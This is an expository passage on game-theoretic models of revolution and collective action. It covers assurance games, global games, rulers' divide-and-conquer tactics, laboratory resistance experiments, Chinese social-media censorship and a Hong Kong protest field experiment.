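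His assumption about safety suits riots better than revolutions. A looter keeps what he takes and a vandal enjoys breaking the window, while people who stay home get neither benefit, so a rioter may need only enough company to avoid arrest. Someone who only wants a new government would share in any new government even if he stayed home, so safety alone is not enough to bring him out.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf tried to combine threshold models with game theory. He noticed that scholars used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that war between states was inevitable and threshold models to argue that revolution was possible, though the two problems have much the same structure. In his combined model, a person acts when she believes strongly enough that others will act. Her payoffs determine how strong that belief has to be, and the belief can change.

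Anna's assurance game shows why this is an improvement. She joins if she thinks the chance that Ben will join is at least one half, a figure that comes from what she would gain and lose. Suppose she judges him by what her acquaintances have done, and three out of ten have joined protests. If she sees one more acquaintance join, her estimate rises to four out of eleven and she stays home. If she sees four more join, it rises to seven out of fourteen and she goes. This version explains both her threshold and when she reaches it, but it leaves open what she should believe before she has seen anyone act.

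### What to expect of people one cannot see

Theorists can answer that question with a global game, a coordination game in which each player has slightly different private information about the payoffs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed the method in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used it in 1998 to study speculative attacks on currencies. Political scientists and economists then applied it to revolutions. Shadmehr presents the standard version simply enough to follow by hand.

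The population is so large that no one person affects the outcome, and everyone decides at once. The revolt succeeds if the share of people who join is greater than *q*. If Anna joins, she loses *c* whether or not the revolt succeeds, and she gets a reward *b* if it does.

| | Revolt succeeds | Revolt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anna joins | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Anna stays home | 0 | 0 |

The table leaves out the benefit of living under a better government, because Anna gets that in the left-hand column whichever row she chooses. She should join if *b* times the chance of success is greater than *c*.

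Suppose *b* is 1, *q* is 0.6, and everyone knows that joining costs each person 0.4. Anna gains 0.6 by joining if she is sure that everyone else will join, but loses 0.4 by joining if she is sure that nobody else will. Both a full revolt and no revolt are therefore equilibria, as in the assurance game between Anna and Ben.

The cost now varies. Part of it is the same for everyone, such as how harshly the police will behave, and part is personal, such as having small children. Anna knows her own total cost but not how much of it other people share. Shadmehr assumes that she has no other information about the common part, so if her cost is 0.4, she has no idea whether that is high or low compared with other people's.

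Suppose that everyone with a cost below some cut-off joins, and that Anna's cost is exactly at the cut-off. The people who join are then those with lower costs than hers. Since she could be anywhere in the ranking, she should think the share of people who join is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The revolt succeeds if that share is greater than *q*, so she puts the chance of success at 1 − *q*. If *q* is 0.6, the chance is 0.4.

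Her expected reward is then *b*(1 − *q*). A person at the cut-off is indifferent between joining and staying home, since people with slightly lower costs join and people with slightly higher costs don't. Her cost therefore equals her expected reward, so the cut-off is *b*(1 − *q*). With *b* = 1 and *q* = 0.6, people join if their cost is below 0.4.

Other cut-offs fail because people whose cost is below zero enjoy revolting and will join whatever others do. Someone whose cost is exactly zero knows this, and thinks there is a 0.4 chance that such people make up more than 60 percent of the population. Her expected reward is therefore at least 0.4, and her cost is zero, so she joins. Someone with a slightly higher cost knows that she and the people who enjoy revolting will join, so he joins too. The same reasoning applies to each higher cost, up to 0.4.

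A similar argument works from the highest costs down. Nobody whose cost is above 1 joins, because even certain success would not be worth it to them. A person whose cost is just under 1 can therefore count only on people with lower costs, which gives her about a 0.4 chance of success. That is less than her cost, so she stays home. By the same reasoning, so does everyone else with a cost above 0.4. Unlike the people in Granovetter's square, who join because they have watched others do it, these people have seen nobody join, and each works out what people slightly bolder or more timid than herself will do.

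The number who turn out depends on the common part of the cost. Suppose the personal part follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Common part of the cost | Share who join | Result when *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 84% | Succeeds |
| 0.35 | 69% | Succeeds |
| 0.40 | 50% | Fails |
| 0.45 | 31% | Fails |

The revolt succeeds if the common part is below about 0.375. At 0.40, half the population revolts and loses, though everyone would have been better off if the rest had joined. If *q* rises to 0.9, the cut-off falls to 0.1. A stronger regime therefore faces a smaller revolt, and it also takes a larger one to bring it down.

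People's actions in this model are always strategic complements, because a larger expected crowd makes Anna's reward more likely. But the single cut-off depends on her knowing little about other people's costs. If everyone also hears the same reliable news about the police, they may again share enough information to support two equilibria, one in which most people join and one in which few do.

### The reward for having been there

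If *b* is zero, so is the cut-off, and the only people who revolt are those who would enjoy it anyway. All the coordination in the model comes from a reward that people who stayed home do not get. In *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, Tyson and Smith explicitly capture the incentive to coordinate by assuming that opponents who rebelled do better after a change of regime than opponents who didn't. Courtois and colleagues complain that recent work on revolutionary leaders sets the free-rider problem aside. These models cannot serve as evidence that revolt is an assurance game, because they assume that it is and work out what follows.

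The reward for taking part can be small compared with what the revolution is worth. Suppose that, as in Tullock's calculation, joining is as bad for Anna as losing $1,000, and that *q* is 0.6. If she is at the cut-off, she puts the chance of success at 0.4, so she joins if taking part in a success is worth more than $2,500 to her. The $1 million that a new government is worth to her doesn't enter the calculation. An extra reward of a quarter of one percent of that amount, available only to participants, is enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

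In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) studied how small violent groups might start a revolution. The paper's influential model ties the extra reward for participants to the value of the new government. In Shadmehr's simplest version of this type of model, everyone benefits from a successful revolution, and participants get a fixed fraction α more. Anna joins if the new government is worth more to her than *c*/(α(1 − *q*)). This threshold is $250,000 if α is 1 percent and $2.5 million if α is 0.1 percent, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero.

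In this version, unlike in Tullock's, misery affects whether people revolt, because helping to overthrow a worse ruler is more rewarding. Whether oppression leads to revolt therefore depends on whether people who suffer more would also get more satisfaction, or more of the spoils, from taking part.

Spoils are the more doubtful of these. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson treated a threat of revolution as likely whenever the poor as a group would gain from one, and suggested that rebels could overcome free riding by sharing the benefits only among those who took part. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, criticised this view, arguing that the leaders of a revolution have no reason to share the benefits this way once they have won.

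Suppose that 100 leaders need 9,900 followers to seize property worth $100 million, and that each participant risks harm as bad as losing $1,000. If victory were certain, an equal share of $10,000 would make joining worthwhile. After the victory, however, the leaders can keep everything and get $1 million each. The followers foresee this and stay home. Even honest leaders can't offer enough if they need too many people. With 200,000 participants, each share would be worth $500, less than the harm each person risked.

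Although Apolte was not writing about global games, his argument applies to any special reward *b* that somebody has to hand over after the victory, but not to one that people feel for themselves. Morris and Shadmehr (2019), in *Inspiring Regime Change*, defend the reward on this ground. They rely on "pleasure in agency", a term from the political scientist Elisabeth Wood's 2003 book on the civil war in El Salvador, which includes the satisfaction of "being part of the making of history". No leader can keep this pleasure for himself, and one person's share does not shrink when others feel it too.

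They also cite research on protests in Turkey, Ukraine, Morocco and Syria that found psychological rewards to be the main motive. They doubt that Iranians who protested after the disputed election of 2009 expected to receive something that other Iranians would not. But they grant that material rewards helped sustain rebel armies in some civil wars, including those in Sierra Leone and Uganda.

Status after victory is partly like spoils and partly like satisfaction. Leaders can promise a post in the new government and then refuse it, so Apolte's objection applies to such posts. The respect of one's neighbours doesn't depend on the leaders, though it may be worth less when more than half of those neighbours also took part. In that case the disgrace of having stayed home may matter more. A penalty of $2,500 for missing a successful revolution has the same effect on Anna's choice as a reward of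 $2,500 for joining it.

Shadmehr objects that pleasure in agency doesn't resolve Tullock's paradox, because it implies there never was one. That is true, but it isn't a flaw if the aim is to find out which game people are in. As with the participants Chong studied, the question is whether people have these feelings and whether the feelings depend on winning. Suppose Anna would be proud of having marched even if the revolt failed, and that this pride is worth $600 to her. It reduces her cost from $1,000 to $400, and she still won't march if she gets nothing else. If the pride were worth $1,100, she would march. In either case, she doesn't need to know how many others are coming.

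George Washington's speech to his troops in December 1776, which Morris and Shadmehr retell, shows how hard the two are to separate. Many of his soldiers were about to go home because their enlistments were ending. He told them that by staying one more month they could do a service to liberty that they would probably never be able to do again, and they agreed. They evidently wanted to have done that service, but we can't tell from the story whether they would have wanted it as much if they had expected to lose. Shadmehr's later model drops the special reward and assumes instead that people care about one another.

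### Leaders, propaganda and doubts about the new regime

A theory of revolt must also explain why a small group would attack a government before anyone else has acted. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, violence by such a vanguard can inform people about how many others oppose the government, and so lead them to join. But there is always an equilibrium in which nobody joins. Shadmehr's version with varying costs does not have this equilibrium, because some people enjoy revolting and others can count on them to take part. If nobody would revolt alone, however much they valued a new government, then anyone who expects everyone else to stay home has a reason to stay home too.

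A vanguard that knows people will stay home whatever it does has no reason to take up arms. Bueno de Mesquita therefore expects active vanguards only in societies where people are already disposed to join if the signs are good. This makes it harder to tell whether a vanguard caused a revolt. Popkin found Communist organisers in the Vietnamese provinces that rebelled in 1930. They may have made the revolt possible, but they may also have been active there because the peasants were ready, in which case sending the same organisers to a quieter province might have achieved nothing.

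In a 2013 model, the economist Chris Edmond added a ruler who can bias the information people receive. Each person gets a private report of the regime's strength, and the ruler can spend resources to make all the reports overstate it. People know he can do this and allow for it, but they can't correct for it exactly because they don't know how strong the regime really is, and so don't know how much he has exaggerated. Under some conditions, the manipulation makes the regime harder to overthrow.

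People may also be unsure whether the next government will be any better. Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2011), in *Collective Action with Uncertain Payoffs*, showed that in this case a person who is too willing to revolt can make others less willing. Suppose, for example, that a revolt succeeds only if both Anna and Ben join, and that either of them loses 1 by revolting alone. The new government is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 4 more to each of them than the present ruler, and a bad one, a tyranny, is worth 14 less. Each has a private source that predicts which it will be and is right three times in four, and the two sources err independently.

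Anna's source tells her that the new government will be good. If Ben joins only when his own source agrees, the probability is 9/16 that he joins and the new government is good, 1/16 that he joins and it is bad, and 6/16 that she would revolt alone. Joining is worth (9 × 4 − 1 × 14 − 6 × 1)/16 = 1 to her on average, so she joins.

Now suppose Ben hates the present ruler so much that he will join regardless of what his source tells him. Anna no longer risks being alone, but the revolt will go ahead even if Ben has heard bad news. She can no longer infer from his joining that his source agrees with hers, as she could when he was cautious. The new government has a three-in-four chance of being good and a one-in-four chance of being bad, so joining is worth ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 14 = −0.5 to her, and she stays home.

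Ben's greater willingness to revolt makes Anna less willing, because she no longer trusts the revolution and wants to stop it. Her choice resembles free riding, but she isn't leaving the work to Ben, since the revolt can't succeed without her.

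## 1997–2015: how a ruler divides opponents in each game

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem in which the ruler is also a player. The ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups, so he fails only if both resist. He can rob both, or rob one and give the other a share of what he takes. A group that resists loses something even when resistance succeeds.

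Cason and Mui (2012) give payoffs for this in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*. Each person the ruler robs loses 6. The ruler gets 3 of that, and the other 3 is wasted. Suppose that resisting costs 1. If he robs both Anna and Ben, each loses 6 by submitting, 7 by resisting alone, and only 1 if both resist. This is an assurance game in which resistance is easy to coordinate, because each will resist if there is at least a one-in-six chance that the other will.

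If the ruler robs only Anna and gives Ben 1 of the 3 he gains, Ben ends up 1 better off by submitting and 1 worse off by helping her, so he submits whatever she does. Anna would resist if Ben joined her, but she knows he won't, so she submits too. The ruler keeps 2 without risk, though he might have gained 6 by robbing both. Cason and Mui cite an argument by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues that Mobutu, the former ruler of Congo, used such tactics to enrich himself at his country's expense without meeting an effective challenge.

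Weingast's remedy depends on the game being repeated. Suppose that if Ben abandons Anna this year, neither of them will ever resist again, and the ruler will rob both every year. By submitting now, Ben receives 1 and saves the cost of resisting, for a total gain of 2, but he loses 6 in every later year. He helps Anna if 2 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ), where δ is again the discount factor. This gives δ ≥ ¼, the threshold that Cason and Mui report. If both are patient enough and each expects the other to help, the ruler robs nobody.

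Cason and Mui object that the ruler can also respond to what happened last year. If Ben defends Anna, the ruler can rob Ben next and pay Anna. Even if Ben hates the ruler enough to give up his share, he has to consider whether Anna would do the same for him, because if she wouldn't, defending her would make him the permanent victim.

Anna and Ben can protect themselves by agreeing beforehand on which acts against either one they will both resist. Weingast applied his theory to England's Glorious Revolution. The Stuart kings had moved against the Whigs with Tory support, but James II antagonised the Tories as well, and in 1688 the two parties united against him. The Declaration of Rights then listed things a king must not do. In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2013) extend the idea to the officials who carry out a ruler's orders. An official may refuse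 an illegal order because she fears punishment once the ruler has gone, but her decision also depends on what she expects her colleagues to do, and a law they all know can give them the same expectation.

### The price of keeping two people apart

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) say the maxim stands for several different ideas, which they try to separate. Their divider is an outsider who loses if a group's members cooperate. He can sabotage communication, pay bribes or impose penalties, both in the stag hunt and in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anna and Ben's payoffs show how much it matters to him which game they are playing.

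When a ruler's two opponents play a prisoner's dilemma only once, both stay home, so he gains nothing by bribing them or cutting their telephone lines. The main threat to him is a group that might change their payoffs, such as an organisation that rewards people for taking part or a congregation that would shame them for staying away. He will want to close such groups down, and his opponents will want to keep them going in secret.

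If Anna and Ben face the same choice every month, they may be able to cooperate, as Taylor showed. In that case the ruler has to pay to stop them. Suppose each protests as long as neither has missed a month, and after any absence both stay home for good. Anna gains 1 by staying home this month but loses 2 in every later month. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 18 today, so a single bribe to her must exceed 17. With a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth only 2, and a bribe just above 1 is enough.

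The divider can also threaten Anna with a penalty for every month she protests. The table gives the smallest bribe or penalty that would leave her indifferent, so the divider has to go slightly higher.

| Discount factor | One-off bribe | Penalty for each month of protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 1.7 |

A threat that people believe is cheaper than a bribe, because the divider has to pay a bribe that works but doesn't have to punish anyone who stays home. Sympathisers can weaken the threat by supporting prisoners' families. If they make up 0.5 of Anna's penalty each month, the divider has to raise the penalty by the same amount to keep the threat as strong.

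Patient people are expensive to bribe, so the divider may prefer to make it less certain that they will keep meeting. An employer could do this by moving workers between towns. If there is a four-in-nine chance each month that Anna and Ben will never meet again, their effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the bribe Anna would accept falls from 17 to 1.

The ruler can also make it harder for them to see who took part. If Ben notices only one absence in nine, Anna's expected loss from missing a month is only a ninth of the 18, so she will stay home for a payment of just over 1. A false report that she stayed home may cost the ruler even less, because Ben gives up for good if he believes it. False reports would do less damage if Anna and Ben each copied what the other did the month before. But Anna would then skip a month for just over 1.7, at a discount factor of 0.9, because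 she could win Ben back by protesting alone the next month. A reliable record of attendance would expose both absences and false reports, as long as the police never find it.

Finally, Anna's price depends on how readily Ben would stop protesting if she did. If he is so devoted that he will march regardless, she can stay home and collect 4 every month without the divider paying her. The divider may therefore benefit from leaving a famous zealot free. In the assurance game this would be a mistake, because Anna will march if she is certain that Ben will.

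### Bribes and rumours in the assurance game

In the assurance game, Anna's payoff from joining Ben is only 1 higher than her payoff from letting him revolt alone, so a bribe just above 1 keeps her home whatever he does. If Ben hears about the bribe, he stays home too, without being paid. The ruler therefore wants the bribe to be public, because Ben will still revolt if it is secret.

In the chicken game, publicity has the opposite effect. If Ben learns that the divider has bought Anna off, he does the job himself, because he would rather do it than leave it undone. The divider then has to pay them both.

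Even Anna, who takes the bribe, ends up with a little over 2, counting the bribe, when she would have had 4 if nobody had offered her one. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, found the same problem in a model of legislators, who accept bribes smaller than what they lose by taking them. They argue that legislators may allow a ban on bribery to avoid this. Anna and Ben could likewise agree in advance on a penalty for taking the divider's money, if they have some way to enforce it.

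Ben could also outbid the divider. He gets 4 if both join and 1 if neither does, so he could give Anna up to 3 for joining and be no worse off. The divider would then have to offer her more than 4 instead of just over 1. But Anna would have to trust Ben to pay her afterwards.

The bribe can be smaller if Anna already doubts Ben. Her gain from joining is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that he joins. If *p* is 75 percent, a bribe of just over 0.5 will keep her home, and if it is below 50 percent, she will stay home without one. Suppose she thinks Ben is 90 percent likely to come unless the divider has bribed him. A rumour that he has taken money will keep her home if she thinks the chance that it is true is more than four in nine. The divider may want to bribe a few people openly to make such rumours believable.

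Rumours of this kind also work in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but much less well against patient people. At a discount factor of 0.5, Anna needs at least an even chance that Ben is a conditional cooperator before she will cooperate. At 0.9 she is more patient, and she cooperates unless the chance falls below one in eighteen, because she risks losing 1 to gain 17.

The ruler can do more damage by paying informers. To fight corruption, Cooter and Garoupa (2014), in *A Disruption Mechanism for Bribes*, recommend that the state offer amnesty and a bounty to whichever of two criminals first secures the punishment of the other, so that neither can trust his partner. A dictator can make conspirators the same offer. Suppose Anna expects that Ben will either join her or report her, and that prison would leave her with −5, compared with 0 for protesting alone. She now joins only if she is at least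 six-sevenths sure he will join, up from one half. The offer can keep her home even if nobody claims the bounty. Conspirators usually respond by telling each member as few names as possible, which protects them from informers but also makes it harder for them to find out how many others are with them.

### Different offers to different people

If a revolt needs 600,000 people out of a million, a ruler can prevent it by openly buying off 400,001. If it needs 900,000, he has to buy off only 100,001. In Kuran's society of ten, he could stop nine people from rebelling by buying off one, the person who would join after seeing a single dissident. But he would have to know who that person was, and Kuran argued that nobody knows this.

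The ruler can also save money by offering people different amounts. Che and Spier (2008) studied this tactic in lawsuits in *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*. Suppose three people each have a claim worth $100,000 against a company, and a trial costs $120,000, split equally among those who sue. Each keeps $60,000 if all three sue and $40,000 if only two do. One person suing alone would lose $20,000, so she wouldn't sue.

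The company offers the first plaintiff slightly more than $60,000, and she accepts because she can't do better in court. The second now has at most one partner, so she accepts slightly more than $40,000. The third can't afford to sue alone, so she accepts any offer, however small. The company pays about $100,000 in all to settle claims that would have brought the three plaintiffs $180,000 after costs. It can make all three offers at once, since each plaintiff can work out what the others will do.

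Che and Spier find that plaintiffs lose more when there are more of them and when the defendant makes the offers one after another. Plaintiffs can do better by agreeing to compensate one another, to vote on settlements, or to refuse any offer that treats them unequally. If they agree to refuse unequal offers, the company in the example can't be sure of settling for less than $60,000 each. But if it offers everyone $10,000 and each plaintiff expects the other two to accept, each will accept as well, because she can't sue alone. A binding vote prevents this, since nobody risks being the only one who refused.

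Cason and Mui describe a similar defence among American airline workers. Airlines in bankruptcy had won concessions from particular unions, and some unions responded by forming Airline Workers United, which spanned occupations and companies.

Rebels can seldom sign contracts or hold votes, so they must rely on weaker substitutes. Factions can promise each other not to negotiate separately, for example, but one that breaks the promise faces only the anger of its former allies.

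### Divide and conquer in the laboratory

Cason and Mui (2007), in *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, ran Weingast's game as an experiment, with one person playing the leader and two playing the people he could rob. With no communication, leaders left both alone in only 7 percent of cases. When the two could tell each other whether they intended to resist, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they talked before or after the leader had chosen. If people cared only about their own earnings, talking should have made no difference, because someone who shares in the takings would never resist. When leaders could read the messages, the two wrote different ones, and leaders used them to decide whom to rob.

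In 2012 Cason and Mui reported experiments with 378 more students at one university in the United States and one in Australia. The instructions used neutral labels and never mentioned leaders or robbery, and the students earned real money based on their choices. In some sessions a group of three stayed together for 50 rounds. In others the groups changed every eight rounds, or whenever an eight-sided die came up 8.

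Few leaders kept trying to rob both people. When leaders tried this in the first ten rounds, the two people successfully resisted 69 percent of the time. After those rounds, 95.5 percent of robberies had one victim and one beneficiary. One would expect this if people need only a one-in-six chance of support to resist a leader who robs them both.

The next table shows how often leaders robbed somebody in the later rounds. Its data on groups that changed every round come from the earlier experiments.

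| | No messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 92.5% | 75.3% |
| Same group for 50 rounds | 67.4% | Below 45% |

Repetition alone was least effective in the version closest to Weingast's theory, in which nobody knew when the group would break up. Leaders still robbed someone 87.9 percent of the time, which isn't reliably different from 92.5 percent. The die gave each group a seven-in-eight chance of another round, far above the one in four that Weingast's remedy requires with these payoffs. But permanent submission is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and most groups ended up much closer to it than to Weingast's remedy.

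Leaders also retaliated as Cason and Mui had predicted. In groups that stayed together for eight rounds, the beneficiary alone resisted the first robbery nine times, and the leader made that person the next victim in eight of those cases. When the victim and the beneficiary both resisted, the leader robbed the beneficiary next in 10 of 13 cases.

To see how much this threat mattered, Cason and Mui ran sessions in which they shuffled the two people's labels every round, so that a leader couldn't tell who had resisted him. The share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and joint resistance nearly tripled, from 8.4 to 24.8 percent, even though the two people couldn't communicate. The mutinous sailors who signed their names in a circle protected themselves in much the same way.

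Private messages helped mainly when they came from the beneficiary. If both people said they would resist, both did so 48 to 70 percent of the time. If the beneficiary did not promise to resist, joint resistance never exceeded 4 percent, whatever the victim said. The victim's willingness to resist was hardly in doubt, so the victim needed to learn the beneficiary's intentions.

Messages may work less well in a revolt than in the experiment, where someone who meant to submit gained nothing by tricking the other person into resisting alone. In Anna and Ben's assurance game, Ben gets 3 if he stays home while Anna joins, but only 1 if both stay home. He wants her to join even if he plans to stay home, so she has reason to discount his promise. She can trust him more if he has already taken a risk, such as signing his name. The students also risked nothing worse than a smaller payment. And since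 defeating the leader always took both of them, nobody could free-ride on the other's resistance, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how common free riding is in revolts.

### What Chinese censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied China's large-scale censorship of social media in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. They collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. The censors left much criticism of the government alone and targeted posts connected with collective action.

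According to Lantern's summary of the paper, censors deleted about 80 percent of posts about events with the potential for collective action, whether they criticised or supported the state, compared with about 10 percent of posts on other topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* describes one such event, the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei on 3 April 2011. Posts about him surged, and so did censorship, which King attributed to the risk of protests.

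This policy would make little sense if officials thought people were in a plain prisoner's dilemma, where Anna would stay home even if she read that half the city was going to march. It fits an assurance game better, though not quite the one in Kuran's theory. In that theory, governments have reason to fear criticism too, because it shows people how many others secretly agree with them. The censors seem to have judged that people who know their neighbours are angry will still stay home unless they also expect those neighbours to act.

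Other explanations are possible. Some people would protest whatever others did, but they still need to know where to go, so deleting the announcement stops them too. In a revolt that needs a fixed number of people, a call to gather might persuade someone that her participation could decide the outcome. Officials may also tolerate complaints because they learn from them which local administrators people hate. A censorship policy is evidence of what officials believe about their subjects, and those beliefs may be wrong.

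A meeting that nobody has to announce is one defence against this kind of censorship. In Leipzig in 1989, people knew that demonstrations followed the Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church, so they could gather without anyone publishing a call to protest. Ordinary social life can serve the same purpose. Cason and Mui suggest that rulers have reason to fear even unpolitical clubs and cafés, where people meet repeatedly and learn whom they can trust.

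A ruler may also prefer to read messages without deleting them. Cason and Mui give the example of a Chinese rule that required microblog users to register under their real names. People may stop writing if they know the ruler is reading, and if they don't know, he learns whom to punish. Private channels protect against both dangers, which remain in a public forum even if it escapes deletion.

### When dividing people backfires

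A bribe works only if Anna believes the ruler will pay. Once she and Ben have stayed home, he has no reason to give her anything, just as victorious rebels have no reason to share their spoils. If she thinks he is only 50% likely to pay, he has to promise more than 2 to match the effect of a guaranteed bribe just above 1. Paying in advance doesn't help, because she can take the money and march anyway. A ruler whose own supporters can hold him to his promises is therefore better at bribery than one who answers to nobody. Opponents can make a ruler's promises less believable by reminding people of the allies he has already cheated.

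Repression can also show people how many others share their opposition. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 40 percent chance that opposition is widespread and a 60 percent chance that it is rare. Ben is 80 percent likely to join if it is widespread and 20 percent likely if it is rare. Anna puts the chance that he joins at 44 percent, so she stays home. The ruler, who knows how widespread opposition is, sends police into the streets 90 percent of the time if it is widespread and 30 percent of the time if it is rare.

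If Anna sees police, she now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that opposition is widespread, and the chance that Ben joins rises to 60 percent. Her gain from joining is 0.2, so she joins unless the police also reduce her payoff from joining by more than that. This assumes that Ben's chances of joining already account for the police. A public bribe carries the same risk. If the ruler offers Ben money and he publicly refuses it, Anna learns both that the ruler feared him and that he can't be bought.

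None of this would matter in a plain prisoner's dilemma, so a ruler who is sure that his subjects are in one would see no reason to hide a crackdown. If he is wrong and they are in an assurance game, they may learn from the crackdown that enough others are willing to revolt.

A ruler can end up poorer even when he succeeds in dividing his opponents. The political science blog Duck of Minerva summarises a working paper by Brenton Kenkel in which a conqueror demands tribute from several groups. Each group divides its effort between producing goods, resisting the conqueror and fighting the other groups. When the groups fight one another they resist him less, so he can demand a larger share of what they have. But they also produce less, and in Kenkel's model the lost production always outweighs the gain from the larger share.

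Suppose a united population produces 100 and the conqueror can take 20 percent, while a divided one produces 40 and he can take 40 percent. He gets 20 from the united population and 16 from the divided one. Kenkel concludes that a conqueror should exploit divisions that already exist but would usually be better off without them. The exception is a country with unproductive groups and rich natural resources. If the country in this example also has oil worth 100, which doesn't depend on anyone's effort, the conqueror gets 40 from a united population and 56 from a divided one.

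Kenkel's conqueror wants as much tribute as possible, but a ruler who expects a united population to kill him would accept 16 instead of 20. The argument therefore applies best to rulers who feel secure. It also concerns groups that fight one another, which is an expensive way for a ruler to keep them divided. Anna and Ben can work, pay their taxes and bear each other no ill will, yet still stay home from a revolt because neither is sure the other will join.

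## 2016–2022: experiments on what people do when told how many others will protest

Researchers can test whether people become more willing to protest as they grow surer that others will. They tell a randomly chosen group how many others plan to protest, tell the rest nothing, and later find out who went.

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) give the full results of their Hong Kong experiment, which they ran around the march of 1 July 2016. Opponents of the Chinese Communist Party marched every year on that date, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a security bill, and the government withdrew it. The organisers of the 2016 march wanted to denounce the chief executive, C. Y. Leung, as corrupt and to win support for democratic parties before an election.

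On 24 June the researchers asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to march. The students also guessed what share of the others in the study planned to march and what share would actually do so. A guess within two percentage points of the truth earned HK$10, a little over one US dollar. Seventeen percent of the students said they would march or probably would. The average guess was 15.8 percent, but individual guesses varied widely.

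The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure of 17 percent. All the students could then revise their estimates of how many would actually go. Two weeks after the march, they reported whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong and completed all three surveys.

The figure of 17 percent implied a larger crowd than some students had expected and a smaller one than others had. Of the students who heard it, 3.1 percent marched, compared with 2.7 percent of those who did not hear it, so a simple comparison would suggest that it made no difference. Cantoni and colleagues therefore separated the students who had guessed too low from those who had guessed too high.

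Hearing the figure led students who had guessed too low to raise their estimate of turnout by 4.5 points and made them 2.1 points less likely to march. Students who had guessed too high lowered their estimate by 9.5 points and became 6.4 points more likely to march. In both groups, each additional point of expected turnout made a student roughly half a point less likely to march. These students treated protest as a game of strategic substitutes, a possibility that Bueno de Mesquita, Edmond and others had ruled out by assumption in their models.

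### Thirty-seven marchers

The percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of students.

| | Marched, among those who did not hear the figure | Marched, among those who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Guessed too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Only 37 students marched. The whole march drew about 26,000 people, while the students had expected 155,000 on average. A bookseller whom the mainland authorities had previously arrested was due to lead the march, but he withdrew that morning, saying he feared for his safety. This may have kept people away.

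The evidence is weaker for the students who had guessed too low. Of the 585 who heard the figure, 8 marched, compared with about 20 if they had marched at the same rate as those who didn't hear it. A difference this large could arise by chance between 5 and 10 percent of the time, so it misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

The result for students who had guessed too high is harder to attribute to chance. Only one of their 19 marchers came from the 113 who hadn't heard the figure. If the figure had made no difference to them, the chance of so few would be less than one in a hundred. But the size of the effect depends heavily on that small count. Had three of the 113 marched, which is about the rate among all students who didn't hear the figure, the effect would have been 4.6 percentage points instead of 6.4. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the effect's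 direction but not of its size.

The researchers relied on students' own reports of whether they had marched, and some students may have lied. To test how honest students were about politics, the researchers had earlier asked half of them sensitive questions directly and asked the other half the same questions in a way that let each student conceal his or her answer. When asked directly, 47 percent supported independence for Hong Kong, and concealment made no reliable difference. But 22 percent admitted to supporting violence in pursuit of political rights when asked directly, compared with an estimated 39 percent when they could conceal it. Students seem to have been willing to speak openly about peaceful opposition, and the march was peaceful. Students who wanted to please the researchers would also have been more likely to claim they had marched after hearing that marching was popular,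 but those who heard this were less likely to say they had marched.

Students who had guessed too high may have learned little about the size of the whole march. Their estimate was only about 7,000 people below the 170,000 expected by similar students who hadn't heard the figure, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet this group responded most strongly. They may have cared less about the size of the crowd than about how many of their fellow students would be in it.

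### Why a larger crowd might keep people home

Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations, and regard their evidence for each as only suggestive. One is that a march needs a certain number of people to get its message across, so students who expect it to reach that number without them have less reason to go. They are like the 12 citizens out of 25 who stay home because the other 13 have already risen. In support, Cantoni and colleagues found that more altruistic students were more likely to march, even among those with similar political views. But altruists might march for many reasons unrelated to a threshold.

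Tullock's objection applies to this explanation too, since one student hardly affects whether a march of tens of thousands is big enough. The explanation works only if students overestimate their own influence or feel responsible for doing a share of the work. When the researchers asked 59 people why they had joined the following year's march, 28 said they had believed it would produce political change. Shadmehr explains the Hong Kong result by students' beliefs about being pivotal, but the researchers did not ask about those beliefs.

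Another explanation is that a larger march is more likely to provoke the police. Students who were asked to imagine marches of between 10,000 and 1.25 million people thought that both success and a violent crackdown became more likely as the march grew. The higher risk of a crackdown can outweigh the safety of being in a crowd. Suppose the police have a 10 percent chance of attacking a march of 50,000, and an attack would injure one marcher in 100. Suppose they have a 50 percent chance of attacking a march of 500,000, where an attack would injure one in 250. Anna's risk of injury is then 0.1 percent at the smaller march and 0.2 percent at the larger one.

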